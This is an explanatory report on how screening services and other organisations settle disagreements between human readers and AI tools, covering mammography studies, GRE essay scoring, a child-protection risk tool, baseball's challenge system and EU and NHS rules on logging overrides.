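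The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal", detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. A less drastic option would be to have one person review a human reader's flag on such a mammogram before calling a full conference. But radiologists found 20 women's cancers because they disagreed with the AI, and both may have missed others.

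#### The rejected alerts

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and the conferences dismissed another 536 women after a radiologist had accepted the alert. PRAIM's results don't show how many of these women had cancer. The researchers planned to follow them for two to three years.

Following the women whose alerts were rejected could also help show whether finding the extra cancers does any good. Of the 204 cancers found after alerts, 61 (30%) were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never cause harm, compared with 17% of the cancers in the control group. Overall, the AI group had 0.6 more in situ cancers and 0.4 more invasive cancers per 1,000 women, and the difference in invasive cancers could be due to chance. If few of the women with rejected alerts go on to develop cancer, some of the disease found through accepted alerts was probably harmless too, but if many do, radiologists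 were rejecting alerts they should have accepted.

### An extra review after two people have cleared the case

In PRAIM, an alert signals that the AI disagrees with one person's reading. Screening services in Hungary, Scotland and Germany have instead used AI to reopen cases that two people had cleared.

#### Hungary

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that left ordinary double reading unchanged. After the human readers had decided not to recall a woman, the AI checked her mammogram. If it flagged something, an additional arbitrator looked at the images with the AI's marks and could still recall her. The AI's maker, Kheiron, employed some of the researchers.

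| Phase | Women | Extra arbitrations | Extra recalls | Extra cancers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First pilot (one site) | 3,746 | 396 | 6 | 6 |
| Wider pilot (four sites) | 9,112 | 1,024 | 22 | 13 |
| Live use (four sites) | 15,953 | 1,186 | 48 | 11 |

The wider pilot covers the same months at the first site, so the two pilots shouldn't be added together. Without the first pilot, the totals are 24 cancers and 70 recalls.

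In the first pilot, every woman recalled had cancer. In the wider pilot 59% did, and in live use 23%. The arbitrators may have been more cautious during the pilots because the women had already been told that their results were normal, and recalling them after that takes some confidence. In live use, women heard nothing until the arbitrator had decided. The number of arbitrators reading each case also fell from three in the wider pilot to one in live use, and the clinics raised the AI's threshold before going live because they couldn't handle so many reviews.

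Even with the higher threshold, the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 10.8% in live use. This added only about 4% to the clinics' existing reading workload. The recall rate rose from 7.7% to 8.0%, and detection from 14.9 to 15.6 cancers per 1,000 women.

Ng and colleagues also calculated that a still higher threshold would have cut the live reviews from 1,186 to 457 and the extra recalls from 48 to 24, while still finding 10 of the 11 cancers. This simulation is fairly reliable because raising the threshold only removes cases that an arbitrator has already ruled on.

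#### Aberdeen

In GEMINI, the Aberdeen study by de Vries and colleagues, a higher threshold would also have missed only one of the extra cancers. The Hungarian procedure only adds work, but GEMINI's main design combines the extra reviews with savings elsewhere and would reduce human readings overall.

#### Germany's third-reader study

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) used the Stockholm arrangement at a German screening unit. Two radiologists and the AI (Transpara) read the mammograms of 15,356 women, and every case that got the AI's highest risk score went to a consensus meeting.

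| | Two radiologists | With the AI as third reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases discussed | 1,403 | 2,264 |
| Women recalled | 689 | 838 |
| Cancers found | 105 (0.68%) | 115 (0.75%) |

Women flagged only by the AI were much more likely to be recalled at the German meeting than at the Stockholm one. The German meeting recalled 149 of 861 such women (17%), and 10 of those 149 (6.7%) had cancer.

Nine of the 10 extra cancers were invasive, and all nine were a hormone-sensitive, slowly dividing type that usually has a good outlook. Four were purely lobular cancers, which often grow in thin strands and form no clear lump. Across the study, the AI caught 13 of 14 lobular cancers and the average radiologist caught seven. But the AI also missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues therefore argue for keeping human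 readers, even though the AI found more cancers than the average radiologist.

They also found no cancers among the women whom the AI had flagged only for calcifications with a score below 75 out of 100. London arbitrators, too, complained of too many calcification flags. Leaving out the lowest-scoring calcification flags might reduce the work of a meeting, but Lehnen and colleagues noticed the pattern after the fact and would need to test it on new cases.

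### What each extra review gained

Several of these studies can be compared by counting what happened after the AI flagged a case that the human reader or readers had cleared:

| Procedure | Reviews (share of women) | Recalls | Cancers | Reviews per cancer | Recalls per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRAIM: same reader looks again | 2,233 (0.9%) | 541 | 204 | 11 | 2.7 |
| Hungary, live: one arbitrator | 1,186 (7.4%) | 48 | 11 | 108 | 4.4 |
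| Hungary, higher threshold (simulated) | 457 (2.9%) | 24 | 10 | 46 | 2.4 |
| Stockholm: meeting of two | 1,898 (3.4%) | 87 | 19 | 100 | 4.6 |
| German third-reader study: meeting of three | 861 (5.6%) | 149 | 10 | 86 | 15 |

PRAIM's second looks seem far more productive than those in the other studies, but their task was easier. An alert appeared after one radiologist had cleared the case, so PRAIM's 204 cancers may include some that the other radiologist had flagged. In Hungary, Stockholm and the German third-reader study, two people had already missed every cancer counted. PRAIM's alert threshold was also much stricter, and the simulated Hungarian threshold suggests how much a stricter threshold alone can raise the yield.

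The other live programmes needed roughly 100 reviews to find each extra cancer, and GEMINI needed 122. But the number of people at each review varied. If each person's review is counted separately, the figures are about 108 in Hungary, 200 in Stockholm and 258 in the German study. Having a single arbitrator check AI flags therefore seems to take the least staff effort, although the Hungarian arbitrators were very experienced and each read about 25,000 mammograms a year.

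The German meeting recalled AI-only flags nearly four times as often as the Stockholm meeting but found only slightly more cancers per 100 flags (1.2, compared with 1.0). If the Stockholm meeting had been dismissing many detectable cancers, the German meeting should have found more than it did. This is only weak evidence that the Stockholm meeting wasn't dismissing many, because the two studies used different AIs and populations, and one of them found only 10 extra cancers.

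The Western Australian simulation left open whether arbitrators would recall more than 6.5% of the women without cancer in newly disputed cases, the level above which the AI would raise the overall recall rate. Among women flagged only by the AI and not found to have cancer, radiologists recalled about 3% in live use in Hungary, 4% in Stockholm and 16% in the German study. So radiologists can dismiss enough AI false alarms to keep recalls down, but they don't always do so. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reaches a similar conclusion from six studies with widely varying recall results. The effect on recall seems to depend on the threshold and on how services settle disagreements, not on the algorithm.

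#### Is the time better spent elsewhere?

In Stockholm, ordinary screening by two radiologists took 111,162 readings and 4,104 discussions to find 250 cancers. If a discussion takes as much work as five readings, that is about 530 readings per cancer. The AI's extra flags led to about 100 discussions per cancer, which is about 500 readings on the same basis, so the work per cancer was similar.

A second radiologist appears to add much less when an AI also reads the mammograms. Adding a second radiologist to one radiologist and the AI required 55,581 more readings, 1,030 more discussions and 160 more recalls, and found eight more cancers, or about one per 7,000 extra readings. The second radiologist's true contribution is probably larger, because their flags also made the discussions more likely to end in recall for women whom the AI had flagged. Even so, a service with too few radiologists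 would probably gain more by having them review AI flags than by having two of them read every mammogram.

### Longer follow-up and new trials

One randomised trial of AI in screening, the Swedish MASAI trial, has published interval-cancer results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compares AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading. MASAI used the AI both to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and to support them as they read. The results measure the combined effect of these uses, so they can't show which way of settling a disagreement works best.

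England's EDITH trial began only in November 2026, so it has no results yet. It should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, as 张 (2026) reports for Xinhua in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, and the NHS will change its screening procedure only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as the current one. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

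## Disagreement procedures in use outside medicine

Some organisations outside medicine already have fixed rules for settling disagreements with an AI, while breast screening services are still testing ways to do so. In a US admissions test, a second human reader scores the answer when the first reader's score and the machine's score are far apart. At a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania, workers need a supervisor's approval to go against the highest risk scores. In professional baseball, players can appeal against a human umpire's call, and the machine's call then stands.

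### Essay scoring: a limit on the gap

The GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, includes essays that trained readers score on a six-point scale. ETS, which runs the test, used to have two people score every essay and let their scores differ by up to a point. It later replaced one of the two readers with e-rater, its essay-scoring software. In *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) set the permitted gap between human and machine scores at half a point.

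Under one rule for scoring essays, a person scores the essay, and that score stands if the automated scorer e-rater gives a score within half a point of it. If the gap is larger, a second person scores the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores.

Half a point is a strict limit because readers give whole-number scores, so e-rater's score has to round to the same number as the reader's. ETS's research summary, *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument*, estimates that a second reader would be needed for 41% of "issue" essays, which argue for a view, and 47% of "argument" essays, which criticise someone else's reasoning. In Sharma and colleagues' mammogram simulation, by comparison, the AI and the first reader disagreed in 12% of cases. Even so, the GRE rule cuts human readings from two per essay to about 1.4 or 1.5, excluding any third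 readings.

A wider limit would save much more. If the gaps between human and machine scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, ETS's two percentages imply roughly these figures for other limits:

| Permitted gap | Issue essays needing a second reader | Argument essays needing a second reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 points (ETS's figures) | 41% | 47% |
| 0.75 points | 22% | 28% |
| 1 point | 10% | 15% |

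ETS allowed its scoring software, e-rater, to differ from a human reader by only half a point before requiring a second human reading. It paid for three or four times as many second readings as it would have needed with the one-point limit it used between humans. ETS chose the stricter limit mainly because e-rater scored some groups differently from human readers. On some issue essays, e-rater scored test takers in China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than human readers did. On some argument essays, it scored African American test takers up to 0.18 standard deviations lower. With the half-point limit and final scores based only on human readings, ETS found no group differences large enough to cause concern.

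The scores seemed no worse than those from two or more human readers. Their correlation with scores on the verbal part of the GRE was the same (0.62), and their correlation with undergraduate grades was 0.22, compared with 0.20 for the human readers' scores. These measures are indirect, since good grades don't necessarily mean a good essay, but an essay has no correct score to check against. The results suggest that a second human reading adds little when the machine agrees with the first.

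Keeping the machine's score out of the average doesn't completely remove the effect of its bias. Suppose an essay deserves a 4 and e-rater gives it 4.6. A reader who mistakenly gives it a 5 is within half a point, so the 5 stands, while a reader who correctly gives it a 4 triggers a second reading. But the bias affects the result only if a human makes the same mistake first.

In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) added a bias to the software to imitate training it on a less able group of test takers. The need for extra readings rose by 5% to 8%, but the final scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring than before, probably because more essays got a second human reading. The Novartis X-ray study found much the same when its AI was used only to trigger human readings.

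The drawback is that the procedure discards a useful machine score. On issue essays, e-rater's scores agreed with a human reader's more closely than a second human's did. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, argued for combining human and machine scores instead. According to the admissions consultancy Inspira Advantage (2026), ETS now averages the human and machine scores when they closely agree, and averages two human scores when they don't. If the limit for close agreement is still half a point, the machine score can change an essay's score by at most a quarter of a point. Because the GRE reports scores in half-point steps, even that small change could sometimes determine which way a score rounds.

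### Child protection: a high score and a supervisor

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 calls a year reporting possible child abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). For each call, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. Before the county had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, workers could look up the family's records, including past contact with child welfare services and criminal history, but the records contain hundreds of items. The tool condenses them into one score for the risk that the children will come to harm or need further intervention.

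The score is only advice for most calls, but investigation is the default for the highest scores, and a worker who wants to close one of those calls needs a supervisor to override the tool. This extra step discourages disagreement only when the worker wants to close a high-scoring call, and it doesn't trigger a review when the worker follows a high score that is wrong.

The worker also sees the score before deciding, so the decision isn't an independent first judgment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a period when a technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores for some calls. It found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

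Workers could probably do this because they had heard the caller's account and could look at the same records as the tool. A radiologist arbitrating an AI flag usually has only the image. But the study treated the tool's corrected score as what the wrong score should have been, and a decision that departs from a faulty score isn't necessarily right for the child.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes a study in which the tool alone would have produced racially biased decisions, and workers reduced the bias by overriding some of them. In another study it describes, workers had received very little information about how the tool worked. They considered it unreliable because its scores were sometimes unexpected, and they made a collaborative game of learning more about it. Their overrides may have been useful, but no one had taught them when to distrust the score.

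It is hard to say how many overrides were correct. An investigation can prevent the harm that the score predicted, which makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. It can also lead to a child's removal from home, which makes the warning look correct whether or not removal was necessary. Comparisons between workers who override often and those who rarely do are also hard to interpret, because different shifts receive different kinds of calls.

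A field experiment with a similar tool shows why the rate of agreement with a score can be misleading. In *Better Together?* (2025), the score strongly predicted later harm, but workers who could see it did not investigate high-scoring children any more often than workers who could not. Investigation rates barely varied with the score, with or without the tool, yet harm to children fell when workers had it.

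One reason for the flat relationship is that the caller's report, including anything the law requires the agency to follow up, often matters more than family history. The tool did shift some preventive services towards children with low scores, but the researchers concluded that this couldn't explain the fall in harm either. Perhaps the tool helped workers choose better among children with similar scores. An auditor who counted only how often workers followed the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

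### Baseball: players decide what the machine reviews

When a baseball batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. Cameras now track every pitch. Since the start of the 2026 season, the batter, catcher or pitcher in Major League Baseball has been able to challenge the umpire's call, and the Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) system then makes the final decision.

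The league's guide, *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), sets out the rules. The player has about two seconds to challenge a call by tapping their cap or helmet, without help from teammates or coaches. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. The umpire's call stands if the cameras failed to track the pitch, which happened with four of 88,534 pitches in the 2025 spring training trial.

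The umpire makes the call without seeing the machine's answer, so the first judgment is independent. The league also protects the players' judgment by delaying pitch-location data and the strike-zone box on live broadcasts, which someone could otherwise use to tip off a player.

Baseball players challenged 10,557 umpire calls in the 2026 season, or 4.35 per game, and the machine overturned 5,686 of them (54%), according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

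The 54% overturn rate covers only the calls that players challenge. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reports that players challenged 2.6% of ball and strike calls in the first three weeks of the season. Called Third's *Anatomy of a Missed Call*, an analysis from a hobby site, finds that the umpire and the machine differ on about 10.9 of roughly 158 calls per game. Umpires are therefore wrong about 7% of the time by the machine's standard, and players are good at picking out the errors.

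Catchers and batters seem to have some ability to tell which close calls are wrong. According to Called Third, umpires are right about 60% of the time on pitches within half an inch of the strike zone's edge, so someone who challenged those pitches at random would win about 40% of the time. Catchers and batters win more often than that, but pitchers do not.

Even so, challenges overturn only about 2.3 calls per game, roughly a fifth of the umpire's errors, and raise the accuracy of all calls from about 93% to 95%. Batters challenge strikes and the fielding side challenges balls. Part-season counts in Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) imply that each side gets about 21% or 22% of the mistakes that hurt it corrected. Catchers' higher success rate may then partly reflect having more mistakes to choose from, since the hobby site counts 6.3 wrongly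 called balls per game and 4.6 wrongly called strikes. This split is less certain than the total, because the league's own guide describes umpires as lenient towards pitchers, which would suggest more wrongly called strikes than balls.

#### The price of a challenge

The limit on failed challenges works like an operating threshold. Let G be the value of getting a call overturned, L the value of the challenge that the team loses if it fails, and p the chance that the umpire was wrong. A challenge is worthwhile if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or

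p > L / (G + L).

If a saved challenge is worth as much as a corrected call, a player should be more than 50% sure before challenging. By the end of the game, a saved challenge is worth almost nothing, so it makes sense to challenge even when the challenge will probably fail. In the spring training trial, the success rate fell from 60% in the first three innings to 43% in the seventh and eighth, which fits this reasoning. In minor-league tests, raising the limit from two challenges per team to three increased challenges per game from 3.9 to 5.8.

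A review takes about 14 seconds, so correcting all 10.9 errors would stop the game for only about two and a half minutes. With full automation, the umpire could announce the machine's call without a review. Minor leagues tried this, but games had more walks and ran longer. Full automation would also have ended "framing", the catcher's skill of making a borderline pitch look like a strike. In a 2023 survey, 60% of players and coaches in the top minor league preferred the challenge system and 16% preferred full automation. Among fans in the 2025 trial, however, 69% favoured full automation in the future. The league kept the human call as the default to preserve the traditional game, and accepted the resulting errors.

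The standard of accuracy is also partly the league's choice. The rulebook describes the strike zone as a three-dimensional box, but a three-dimensional version of the system called strikes on curving pitches that only nicked an edge. The league switched to a flat zone over the middle of the plate, which matched traditional calls better. NBC Sports' *MLB's new ABS challenge system explained* notes that the tracking technology also has a margin of error. Some overturned calls on the closest pitches may therefore have been right.

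### Language models as second screeners

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, also make thousands of yes/no decisions. Two people usually screen the titles and abstracts independently, then discuss their conflicts or ask a third person. A language model can replace one of the two screeners, and a human still resolves each conflict. The remaining screener's judgment is independent as long as that person doesn't see the model's answer before deciding.

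Errors in screening abstracts have different consequences from errors in medicine. Wrongly keeping an abstract means reading one unnecessary paper, while wrongly dropping one may lose a study from the review for good. If the numbers were the same as in the earlier example of 10,000 people, keeping every abstract that either screener wanted would find six more relevant studies than having a human settle the conflicts, but the team would have to read more than 1,000 extra papers. Settling the conflicts is therefore probably worthwhile even here, unless the team must find every relevant study.

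Tests on finished reviews could make a model look better than it would be on a new question, because its training data may include the published reviews and their lists of studies. Some conflicts will come from vague inclusion criteria, and rewriting a criterion can settle many of those at once.

### How the procedures compare

| Procedure | Independent first judgment? | What triggers a review | Who prevails | Can anyone check the truth later? |
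| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRE essays, original rule | Yes, the reader's | A gap above the limit | Humans | Only indirectly, through more readings or other measures |
| Allegheny hotline | No, the worker sees the score first | A worker who wants to close a call with a very high score | The tool's recommendation, unless a supervisor overrides it | Partly, but an investigation changes the outcome |
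| Baseball | Yes, the umpire's | A player's challenge | The umpire by default, the machine if challenged | Yes, within seconds, by the league's definition |
| Review screening with a language model | Yes, if the model's answer stays hidden | Any conflict | A human | Mostly for papers that someone reads in full |

What triggers a review largely determines which errors get a second look. An automatic comparison catches any large disagreement, whoever would benefit from correcting it. A challenge system depends on people who notice errors and have a reason to object. That works in baseball because every wrong call hurts one of two teams, and both are watching. At the hotline, a family can't challenge the score before the county decides whether to investigate. When a radiologist and an AI read a scan differently, the patient usually doesn't know, so a medical service that relied on challenges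 would miss most of its errors.

A procedure is easier to adjust when the people running it can check which decisions were correct. Baseball can calculate after one season how many errors its two-challenge limit leaves uncorrected, because the cameras also track the pitches nobody challenges. ETS can pay for extra human readings of a sample of essays on which the reader and the machine agreed. Allegheny has no equally direct check, because it can't observe what would have happened to the same child under the opposite decision.

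## Recording overrides: law, liability and what logs show

A supervisor at the Allegheny hotline has to approve some overrides, but approval doesn't show whether an override was right. To find out, an organisation has to record each disagreement in enough detail to compare it with what happened later.

### What a log has to contain

| Entry | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| The person's first judgment and its time | Shows that the person answered before seeing the AI's output |
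| What the AI displayed, and when | Reveals early hints, such as the "normal" tags on the German worklists |
| The AI's score and any area it marked | Allows recalculation at other thresholds, and a check on whether the AI marked the right place |
| Software version and threshold | Keeps flags from different settings apart |
| The final decision and who made it | Shows who overruled whom |
| The reason | May explain the override |
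| The later outcome | Shows who was right |

The log has to record the AI's threshold for flagging a case, which is easy to leave out. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks of live testing, so a score that counted as a flag one week might not have counted the next. The log also has to include cases where the human and the AI agreed, because without them nobody can calculate the disagreement rate or look for mistakes that both made.

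appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a practical guide to compliance, recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and "user changes". A log of changes alone would miss everyone who saw the AI's answer and kept their own.

The outcome is the hardest entry to fill in, because it may arrive years later and in a different database. English breast screening already tracks outcomes for its human readers. Under the NHS's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, readers discuss their recall rate, positive predictive value, cancer detection rate and "discrepant cancer rate" at an annual appraisal. Another system combines screening records with the cancer registry to compile a screening history for each eligible woman diagnosed with breast cancer. If those records also held the AI's readings, services could check overrides in the same way.

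### Why an override rate isn't enough

Suppose three radiologists each see 100 AI flags on mammograms they had cleared, and 10 of each 100 women have cancer.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B | Radiologist C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags dismissed | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Cancers among them | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Flags accepted | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Cancers among them | 9 | 2 | 10 |

A and B both override the AI 80% of the time, but A catches nine of the ten cancers and B catches two, the same number that picking 20 flags at random would catch on average. C makes no mistakes and has the highest override rate.

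Very high override rates can also be right in practice. In the chest X-ray check by Topff and colleagues, the hospitals confirmed 35 relevant misses among 5,289 mismatches, so a radiologist could have dismissed 99% of the mismatches and been correct every time.

Within a few weeks, further tests would show nine cancers among A's 20 recalls and two among B's. That comparison is fair only if both radiologists get similar cases, and it leaves out the cancers they dismissed. Radiologists rejected about half of the alerts in the German rollout described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, and only longer follow-up can show how often they were right. In the meantime, a service could ask another radiologist to read a random sample of dismissed cases, though a second opinion would not establish whether those patients had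 cancer.

### How informative the reasons are

A reason is most useful if someone can check it. An auditor can compare "unchanged since the 2023 mammogram" with the 2023 images, but has little to check if the reason given is "clinical judgment".

Even a specific reason may not separate good overrides from bad ones. In the London reader study, arbitrators said that earlier images had changed their decision only slightly more often when they dismissed a cancer than in all the cases they arbitrated with the AI. That reason would therefore hardly help an auditor find the mistakes, although a better test would compare the dismissed cancers with flags the arbitrators were right to dismiss.

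The reasons for overrides may be more informative about the AI than about the person. For example, the London readers' complaints about calcification flags pointed to a possible weakness in the AI. A service could check whether such complaints were justified by recording the type of finding behind each dismissed flag and linking it to outcomes.

Override logs don't record some of the ways an AI affects its users. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used software that looks for brain bleeds. About 31% agreed that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their decisions, and 6% agreed that they looked less carefully when the AI reported nothing. If a radiologist looks less carefully and then agrees with the AI, there is no override to log. The 6% may be too low, since people don't always notice that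 they are being less careful or want to admit it.

Giving reasons also takes time. At 15 seconds each, reasons for all 2,233 German alerts would add about nine hours of work across 260,739 examinations. Reasons for all 5,289 X-ray mismatches would add 22 hours to a first review that took less than five. People who have to explain thousands of routine dismissals will probably start picking the quickest option, so a service with that many alerts would learn more from careful reasons for a random sample.

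### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules on human oversight and logging for "high-risk" AI systems. Most diagnostic AI qualifies because it needs an outside assessment as a medical device, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Biometric systems have the earlier start date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for hospitals could still change before 2028, because the European Commission has proposed a revision of medical device law that would limit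 how far the AI Act applies to devices.

#### The power to override

The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The system's provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI's output. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to record their own answer first, give a reason for an override or send a disagreement to another person. Even the weakest method for settling disagreements seems compatible with it, as long as a human makes the final decision.

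The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them can be the system's operator, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

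This is believe-the-negative with three parties, since action follows only if the AI reports a match and both reviewers confirm it. The rule protects people from false matches but doesn't catch matches that the AI misses. Both reviewers start from the AI's answer, so their errors may overlap with the AI's more than if they had judged the images first.

#### What the log must record

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the logging rule. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace how the system worked and spot risks. For remote biometric identification, the log must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for other systems, and it never explicitly asks for a person's first judgment or the reason for an override.

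*Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that keeping a log and making oversight possible are separate duties. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging rule and still fail to support oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) goes further and argues that logs of system events alone don't meet Article 12 where people and AI work together. It proposes that logs also record when a person exercised oversight and who owned the final decision. Regulators may not share this interpretation of the law.

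Recording what the AI did can take little work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging in about 32 person-hours over two working days. Its log identified the client organisation using the AI, but not the individual user. Identifying the person who checked a result would have required changing how users log in, and could have conflicted with data privacy.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to keep its logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for breast screening, where the NHS studies followed women for 39 months to count the cancers that readers had missed. A service that deleted its logs after six months would lose the AI's scores before it could find out which dismissed flags were right. The word "appropriate" gives services a good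 argument for keeping logs longer, although data protection law may set limits.

### NHS rules and records

The NHS breast screening programme requires two human readers, so an AI can't replace one of them in routine work. The UK National Screening Committee's *Advice for NHS breast screening services on the use of AI* (2021) said that adding AI would count as a major modification, involving a rigorous evidence review and a public consultation. 张 reports that two radiologists were still reading each mammogram when the EDITH trial began in November 2026.

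The record system was another obstacle. At the time of the study Kelly and colleagues published in March 2026, the national software could not automatically write an AI's results into a woman's record. It also required an "assessment reason" for each recall, which the AI didn't provide. Eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed relied on paper to organise reading, and staff valued it as a check that women got the correct results. A service that wanted to log disagreements with an AI would have needed a separate system and a way to match it to the national records.

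### How mock jurors judge the radiologist

A detailed log could also become evidence against the person who overrode the AI. Researchers have tested this in two experiments, in which members of the public read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and decided whether the radiologist was at fault. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, which had more than 1,300 participants. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gives the counts for the second, which had 282.

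| Experiment | What participants read | Sided with the patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | No AI involved | 56% |
| First | The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| First | The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| First | The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |
| Second | The AI found the bleed; the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result | 75% (106 of 142) |
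| Second | The AI found the bleed; the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result | 53% (74 of 140) |

Disagreeing with a correct AI made the radiologist look considerably worse, but reading the scan first removed most or all of that penalty. The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI, although those figures come from different experiments. (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says that jurors were "almost 50%" more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, but the counts give 41%.)

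In the second experiment, the radiologist looked at the scan twice, the first time before seeing the AI's result. Jurors may have rewarded the extra effort, the independent judgment or both. A comparison with a radiologist who looked twice, both times after seeing the AI's result, would help separate the two.

Participants in the second experiment always knew that the AI had been right and that the patient had suffered brain damage, so they never judged a radiologist who gave up a correct answer because of an AI. In an earlier experiment, Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 US adults about physicians who accepted or rejected an AI's advice. The researchers concluded that potential jurors look surprisingly favourably on the use of AI, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Both studies suggest that following the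 AI is legally safer for a doctor than overriding it, whether or not it is better for the patient.

### When the AI's result stays on file

In the survey on brain bleed software, 32% of radiologists were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images. It also cites a survey in which over 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

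Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether a permanent record changes decisions. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In three of the sessions they saw results from a fake AI, which was wrong on 12 X-rays. The researchers told them either that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file or that they would be deleted. The error rates on those 12 X-rays were:

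| Session | False alarms (8 healthy patients) | Missed cancers (4 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result kept, with a box around any suspicious area | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Radiologists followed the AI's false alarms more often when they believed its results would stay on file. They also missed more cancers under that condition, but this difference could be due to chance. Both differences amount to very few readings across the five radiologists analyzed, about two out of 40 for false alarms and one out of 20 for missed cancers. Seeing a wrong AI result increased errors far more than believing the result would be kept.

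The effect could be larger in a hospital, because nobody in the experiment faced a real lawsuit. It could also be smaller where people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's result, since these radiologists saw it while they were reading.

### Logging without pushing people to agree

Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror experiments, describes the incentive in Penn State's account: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The radiologist's caution then leads to unnecessary tests for the patient. Deleting the AI's results would weaken the incentive but would also destroy the evidence a service needs to evaluate its overrides.

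Recording the first judgment before the AI's answer appears is a better solution. It gives auditors an independent answer to compare with the AI's, and the second juror experiment suggests it also protects the radiologist. It can't remove all the pressure, because about half of the jurors still blamed a radiologist who had read the scan first.

A form that requires a written reason only for overriding the AI can add to the pressure to agree, because agreeing is less work. A service can avoid this by asking for a reason after every disagreement, including when someone switches to the AI's answer. It could also start requiring reasons at some sites before others. If radiologists at the earlier sites began accepting more flags without finding more cancers, they would probably be agreeing defensively because of the log.

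A log linked to outcomes can also help defend a radiologist. Jurors in the first experiment were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates, and a service can calculate those rates for its own AI only if it keeps such a log. If a radiologist in the Stockholm trial were accused of ignoring a flag that only the AI raised, they could point out that about one in 100 such flags led to a cancer diagnosis, although that figure excludes interval cancers.
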